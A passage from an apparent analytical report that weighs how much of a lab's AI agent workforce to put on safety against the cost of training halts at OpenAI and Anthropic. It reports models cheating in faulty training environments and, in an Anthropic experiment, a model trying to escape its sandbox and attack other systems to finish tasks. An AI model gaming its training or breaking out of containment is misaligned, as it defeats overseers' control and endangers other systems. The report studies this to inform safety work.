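| 25 days (both OpenAI halts) | 7% | 13% | 34% |
| 42 days | 12% | 22% | 51% |

A laboratory whose progress depends mostly on experiment chips can keep a large standing share of its agents on safety, because this slows it very little. But all of these shares are too high if a halt stops only part of the work. If two weeks without RL set OpenAI back only one week, the break-even share at λ = 0.5 falls from 7.5 to 3.8 percent. If the safety agents also prevent only half of the halts, it falls to 1.9 percent.

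It is hardest to judge whether safety work prevents halts at all. OpenAI spent much of August strengthening its research environments but left a gap elsewhere and had to stop again in September. Anthropic's large security effort in the spring left out evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the summer's incidents happened.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that finding faulty environments early can prevent the kind of behaviour that led to the pauses. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating or had already led a model to cheat. In cybersecurity simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete its tasks. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. However, Anthropic doubts that cheating in training was the only cause of its own incidents.

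More agents would help with this work only up to a point. By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, partly because a person had to judge each one that the automated review flagged. Some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training. A laboratory that assigns 7.5 percent of its agents to finding such faults also needs people, or checks it trusts as much as people, to act on what the agents find.
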